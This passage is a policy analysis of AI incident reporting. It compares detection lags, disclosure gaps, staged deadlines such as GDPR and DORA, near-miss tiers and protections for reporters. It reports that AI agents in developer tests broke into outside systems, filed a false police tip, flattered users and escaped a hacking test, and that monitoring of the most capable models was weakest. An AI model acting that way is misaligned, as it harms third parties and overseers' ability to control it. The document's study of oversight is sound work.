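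Anthropic took three days to tell the victims of the break-ins but nine to tell the police about the false tip, and it considers the October cases much less serious. A severity scale would also require faster notice for more serious incidents. But the difference may be a coincidence, because Anthropic had several agencies to contact in October and may have needed longer to work out what its models had done on each site. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day, although California officials later said that the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

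The visa case also shows that a long detection lag does not always mean an incident was hard to find. One model made the same kind of mistake in May and August, and Anthropic discovered both batches at about the same time. The May application had gone unnoticed for at least 16 weeks and the last August ones for perhaps three, a difference due entirely to when someone looked.

If a company reviews its records every 90 days and incidents occur evenly over time, an incident waits 45 days on average before the next review, and up to 90. With weekly reviews, the average falls to three and a half days. Detection would probably take longer in practice, because reviews can miss incidents. But developers control how often they review their records, so they can set a target for it. A company can promise to search each week's records for known kinds of problems, and an auditor can check that it did,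 even though the company can't promise to notice every incident within a week.

Publishing an incident can also help other companies detect their own sooner. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and by the third day had found incidents dating back to April. If OpenAI had waited two months to publish, Anthropic might have kept running the same faulty tests all summer.

### Who notices first

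People, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the production incidents examined in the 2025 study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues. Sidhu and colleagues see this as evidence of systematic gaps in automated monitoring, but they also warn that adding monitors creates more alerts for people to check. Checking an alert doesn't always lead to action. OpenAI's staff investigated the June alert and advised that the test need not stop.

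An automated alarm clearly started the developer's response in only one of the 11 rows of the first table, at OpenAI on 19 July, and the victim had already announced that break-in. In the other rows where the discoverer is known, it was usually a user, an outside researcher or an employee doing a special review.

The two results aren't directly comparable. Production incidents include ordinary faults such as outages and slow responses, which software can measure easily. A false witness report looks like any other completed form unless the monitor is able to detect that the model should not have sent it. Cases that outsiders discover are also more likely to become public, so the first table probably overstates their share.

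How quickly people complain depends partly on who is harmed. ChatGPT users could see the flattery on their own screens. The Philadelphia police had no reason to suspect that an AI system had written one of their tips, and the organisations that Anthropic contacted in July didn't know that anyone had broken in. When a model harms third parties and no user is watching, its developer may be the only one able to connect the harm to the model.

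Monitoring was also weaker in testing than in released products. Both companies had removed safeguards to measure what their models could do. OpenAI concludes that the safeguards in its products would have recognised the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, and Anthropic says that those on its released models would have blocked the July break-ins. These claims imply that the companies monitored their most capable models least closely. Both claims are plausible but hard to test from outside.

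### What the disclosed cases leave out

The table above includes only disclosed incidents, which distorts the averages in both directions. Incidents that nobody ever notices are left out instead of counting as very long delays, so developers look faster than they are. Companies may also not disclose harmless incidents that they caught within minutes, which would make them look slower.

Suppose a company has ten incidents. It catches four within an hour and doesn't publish them, finds three after 60 days and publishes those, and never finds the other three. The public record would show an average detection time of 60 days, and readers couldn't tell from it that the company caught 40% of its incidents within an hour and missed 30%.

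Differences in openness also distort comparisons between companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection compiled mostly from public documents, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports that accompany its models, and three from an OpenAI post. Anthropic may have seven times as many incidents listed only because it published more, not because its models misbehave more often. The collection also can't rule out "much more severe incidents" that companies didn't report or catch.

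The known cases appear to be a small sample. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed in November 2026 against five AI companies, cites reports that developers were investigating thousands of events in which models had acted without human control. Its examples include an attempt to hack a university's digital library and access to an Australian government health database. These are allegations in a lawsuit that seeks to halt frontier AI development, and the total may include many trivial events. But even if only one in a hundred of several thousand events affected an outsider, there would be dozens of such cases, several times as many as in the table.

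## Do short reporting deadlines help, or only produce early and poor reports?

A reporting deadline can only shorten the delay after a company has noticed an incident. In the cases with usable dates, that delay was usually the smaller part of the time between incident and report, but it can still be long. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta report in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first.

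The Frontier Model Forum, to which OpenAI belongs, argues that if a deadline assumes a company has already found the root cause or measured the full impact, the company will either send a "premature and unreliable" report or face an unrealistic burden.

That objection to such deadlines is fair, because engineers may not know on the first day whether an agent broke into a system by itself or because an attacker told it to. But Australian officials could protect the portal without knowing that. They needed to know which system the agent had entered, when, and whether the way in was still open.

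### Asking for little at first

Staged reporting avoids this problem, because the first notice can be short. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required it for breaches of personal data since 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has also required it of banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025.

| | GDPR | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| **First notice** | 72 hours after the company becomes aware | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness |
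| **Intermediate report** | Further details as they emerge, with no fixed date | 72 hours after the first notice |
| **Final report** | None required | One month after the intermediate report |
| **Less serious events** | No report if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | Firms may report significant cyber threats voluntarily |

Suppose a bank notices at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March that its payment system is failing, and decides at 3 p.m. that the incident is major. Its first notice is due at 7 p.m. If it sends the notice then, the intermediate report is due at 7 p.m. on Thursday and the final report in early April. Only the final report has to give the root cause, so the bank has about five weeks for the analysis the Forum is concerned about.

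The 24-hour limit discourages the bank from delaying its decision. If it classifies the incident at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, it has one hour left instead of four. But the limit has a gap, because a firm that doesn't classify an incident as major until Friday then gets four hours to report it. New York's AI law has a similar weakness if its 72 hours run from the developer's own determination that an incident occurred.

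A first notice can also be wrong. If a developer names the wrong customer account as the source of an attack, the victim may spend a day searching in the wrong place. The form should therefore separate what the developer has confirmed from what it suspects, and the authority shouldn't punish an honest correction.

Even an accurate early notice may not help if its readers can't connect it with what they know. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face said when it announced its break-in that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. OpenAI still took four days to identify its own agents' role.

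### What the older regimes have found

Schwab and colleagues point out that mature regimes such as the GDPR combine a deadline with a named authority and fines for late reporting. In 2020 Ireland's data protection authority fined Twitter €450,000 under the GDPR, partly for reporting a breach late. Staff at the American parent company had recognised the breach by 3 January 2019 at the latest, but the Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible, learned of it on 7 January and notified the regulator the next day. The regulator held that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January. The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 in 2021 for reporting a breach 22 days late.

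Twitter's delay occurred because a message moved slowly inside the company. A longer deadline would have excused the delay without improving the report. The same kind of delay could easily occur between a developer and a separate company that runs its tests.

The volume of reports has been a bigger problem. A few months after the GDPR took effect, the UK's data protection regulator said it was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line. It said roughly a third of the callers decided, after talking to its staff, that they had nothing to report. It also complained of incomplete reports. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 443 breach notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2026, 22% more than the year before.

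In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach, and requiring reports only when the breach is likely to put people at high risk. It also proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws. The higher threshold would do more to reduce the number of reports than the extra day, which only changes when they arrive.

Short deadlines aren't the main cause of poor reports. Drug companies had up to 15 days to file expedited trial reports, yet few of those the FDA sampled were useful. I know of no study that compares the quality of reports on the same kind of incident under short and long deadlines, which is the comparison required to support the Forum's argument.

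There is better evidence that mandatory reporting itself can reduce harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites a 2023 study by Kesari of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because they deterred careless security. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. These estimates concern who must report and what, so they provide little evidence on whether a three-day deadline is better than a fifteen-day one.

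Reports also cost money to write and read. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed a 72-hour rule for critical infrastructure in 2024, it expected about 210,000 reports over 11 years, at a cost of $1.4 billion to industry and $1.2 billion to the federal government, or roughly $12,000 per report. That average includes the cost of reading the rule and setting up systems, so one more report would cost much less. Nearly half the total cost falls on the government, so a legislature that budgets only for the companies' costs will leave the receiving office short of staff.

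### How many reports can an office read?

The Forum also objects that broad duties produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost. This risk depends on how many near misses there are, and estimates from medicine vary widely. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, and an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

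Suppose an AI authority receives five reports of harmful incidents a week and has three analysts, who can each assess ten reports a week. If 82% of all incidents are harmless near misses, including them brings the total to about 28 reports a week, which the analysts can manage. If there are 300 near misses for every harmful event, the total is 1,505. After one week the backlog would be 1,475 reports, or about 49 weeks' work, and a serious report at the back of the queue would wait nearly a year.

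Tiers solve this problem for the serious reports. If the analysts always handle reports of the five harmful incidents first, those never wait behind the others. For near misses, the authority can accept monthly batches, read a sample and count the rest by type.

Companies could misuse a slower queue by calling a serious event a near miss. A short list of events that always go into the fast queue limits this. The pre-harm triggers described earlier, such as the theft of a dangerous model, are obvious candidates. As an example of what happens when the line is vague, Wei and Heim describe US car manufacturers that had to hand over documents about safety defects but denied that the defects existed or had anything to do with safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for exactly the faults investigators had identified.

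Overlapping reporting duties add work. Twenty-two US federal agencies had at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents by 2023, some of them duplicates. If an agent stole customer data from a European bank, the bank might have to report under both the GDPR and DORA while the developer reported under the AI Act. A shared form would save some of this effort and make it easier to see that all three reports are about the same event.

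### Protecting people who report

A candid report can become evidence against the company that wrote it, as Hoefer warns, and may reveal to competitors how a model works. Wei and Heim note that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, so a reporting duty without legal protection could leave investigators with less information.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. Convergence Analysis' *AI Incident Reporting* (2024) describes it as a voluntary, confidential scheme with limited immunity for people who report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the FAA generally can't use the report to enforce its rules.

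Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude, but no other aircraft is nearby. If she reports the mistake within 10 days, she can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. Reporting is voluntary, so a pilot who misses the deadline loses the protection but isn't fined for reporting late. The same approach would suit AI near misses well, because an authority can't easily fine a company for hiding something that nobody outside the company knows about.

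Copying the scheme may be difficult. US railways set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim expect AI to have similar trouble, since developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Aviation's other voluntary programmes also rely on labour unions, which are rare at AI companies.

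Anonymity would be weaker too, because removing the names wouldn't hide much from people in the field. Thousands of pilots could have made that altitude mistake, but a report that an unreleased model escaped from a hacking test might come from a team of twenty people at one of only five or six companies.

The law can protect a report without protecting the conduct it describes. Under a 2022 US law on cyber incidents, courts can't admit a required report as evidence, but plaintiffs can still obtain the company's ordinary records and use them to prove the same facts. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from use in court. Doctors might not act as they said they would, but their answers suggest that fear of lawsuits affects reporting.

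*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or "good faith" credits with regulators for companies that disclose near misses. A credit might reduce a later fine. Full immunity would be much harder to justify, because a company could report a dangerous practice every month without stopping it.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and colleagues propose protecting trade secrets through "differential disclosure", which gives recipients different amounts of information. If an agent escapes from a test, for example, the government might receive the full logs, other developers a description of the faulty setting, and the public a summary. The other developers can then check their own tests without learning how the model was trained.

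### What the AI proposals recommend

| Proposal | First report | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim | Shortly after discovery for severe incidents, with later amendments | Usually voluntary, and without punishment |
| Dixon and Frase | "In a timely manner" | Voluntary and public channels for whatever the mandate doesn't cover |
| GovAI | Early, encouraged by legal protection | Mandatory |
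| Ortega | Within 24 hours of discovery | Mandatory if they weaken a safety claim |
| Frontier Model Forum | After enough time for thorough analysis | Mostly voluntary |

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and medicines. They describe a system by seven choices: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident it covers, whether harm must have happened, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterwards. They give most weight to the purpose. Learning depends on people volunteering their mistakes, while accountability requires the power to punish people for them, so Wei and Heim suggest running a separate system for each.

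In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose three channels: compulsory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from organisations and individuals, and reports from the public, including journalists. They propose all three because each misses things the others catch. Voluntary reporting in US healthcare left out incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. They also want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, as happens in transport.

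The public channel matters most when no company can report the incident. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) uses this example to argue for independent reporting that also covers open models and agents. If such a worm got loose, the model's developer might learn about it from the news, while the worm's victims would have the useful information.

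GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, responds to that summer's break-ins. Kara would require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. He also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules on what data developers must keep, and a trial of "safe harbor" protection for companies that report early and candidly. None of his seven main recommendations sets a deadline in hours. The data-retention rule may improve reports as much as extra time would, because a company can't reconstruct an incident from logs it has deleted.

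*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the most demanding deadline, giving developers 24 hours to tell the government about an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. An incident is any event that weakens one of the case's claims. Suppose one claim is that the model can't help someone without hacking experience to attack a power grid, and the developer finds a user getting such help. The developer would have to report this within 24 hours, even if the attack never took place.

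The first report Ortega proposes would briefly describe the events, their effects and what the developer has done about them. His deadline matches those of other dangerous industries. US nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity. Laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of a genetically engineered organism, and airlines must report an accident immediately. These duties cover near misses as well. In 2024 a nuclear plant had to report that a secondary containment building had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down.

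The definition's advantage is that a developer does much of the thinking before the incident, when nobody is in a hurry. Its weakness, which Ortega acknowledges, is that a developer can reduce what it has to report by claiming less. He suggests letting the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims. He doesn't settle how strong the evidence against a claim must be. On a broad reading, every serious jailbreak would weaken a claim about safeguards and trigger the 24-hour deadline. The scheme also covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed the 2026 break-ins that began in tests.

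### Is anyone ready to act on the reports?

A short deadline helps only if the recipient can use the time it saves. If a company sends a report at 6 p.m. on Friday to an office that opens at 9 a.m. on Monday, the report goes unread for 63 hours. Ortega therefore wants the developer and the agency to have contacts on duty around the clock, as the US nuclear regulator does. On 11 September 2001, aviation officials were able to close US airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center because they already had the staff and the authority.

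The EU's AI Office judged the information OpenAI gave it about the Hugging Face break-in insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. They add that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but many of them work on research funding and industrial policy. Its workload is growing because, under the Digital Omnibus, some providers will report to it instead of to national authorities, as Schwab and colleagues note. The AI Act gives authorities seven days to take measures after a report on a high-risk system, but no authority has yet had to meet that limit.

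In California, reports go to an emergency office that already runs a 24-hour warning centre for events such as fires and chemical spills. Its staff can take a report at any hour, but they may not be able to judge one about stolen model weights. SB 53 sets no deadline for the office to assess what it receives. *Trust but Verify* lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the paper, has since joined the office, so it has at least some expertise in the subject.

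Outsiders need a way to check whether authorities act. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses reporting systems partly by whether officials have published records since 2024 of receiving or handling specific AI incidents. California's annual totals, with the companies' names removed, would barely meet this test. California could make them more informative by adding the median time between a report's arrival and its first assessment by a person, and the number of reports that led to any action.
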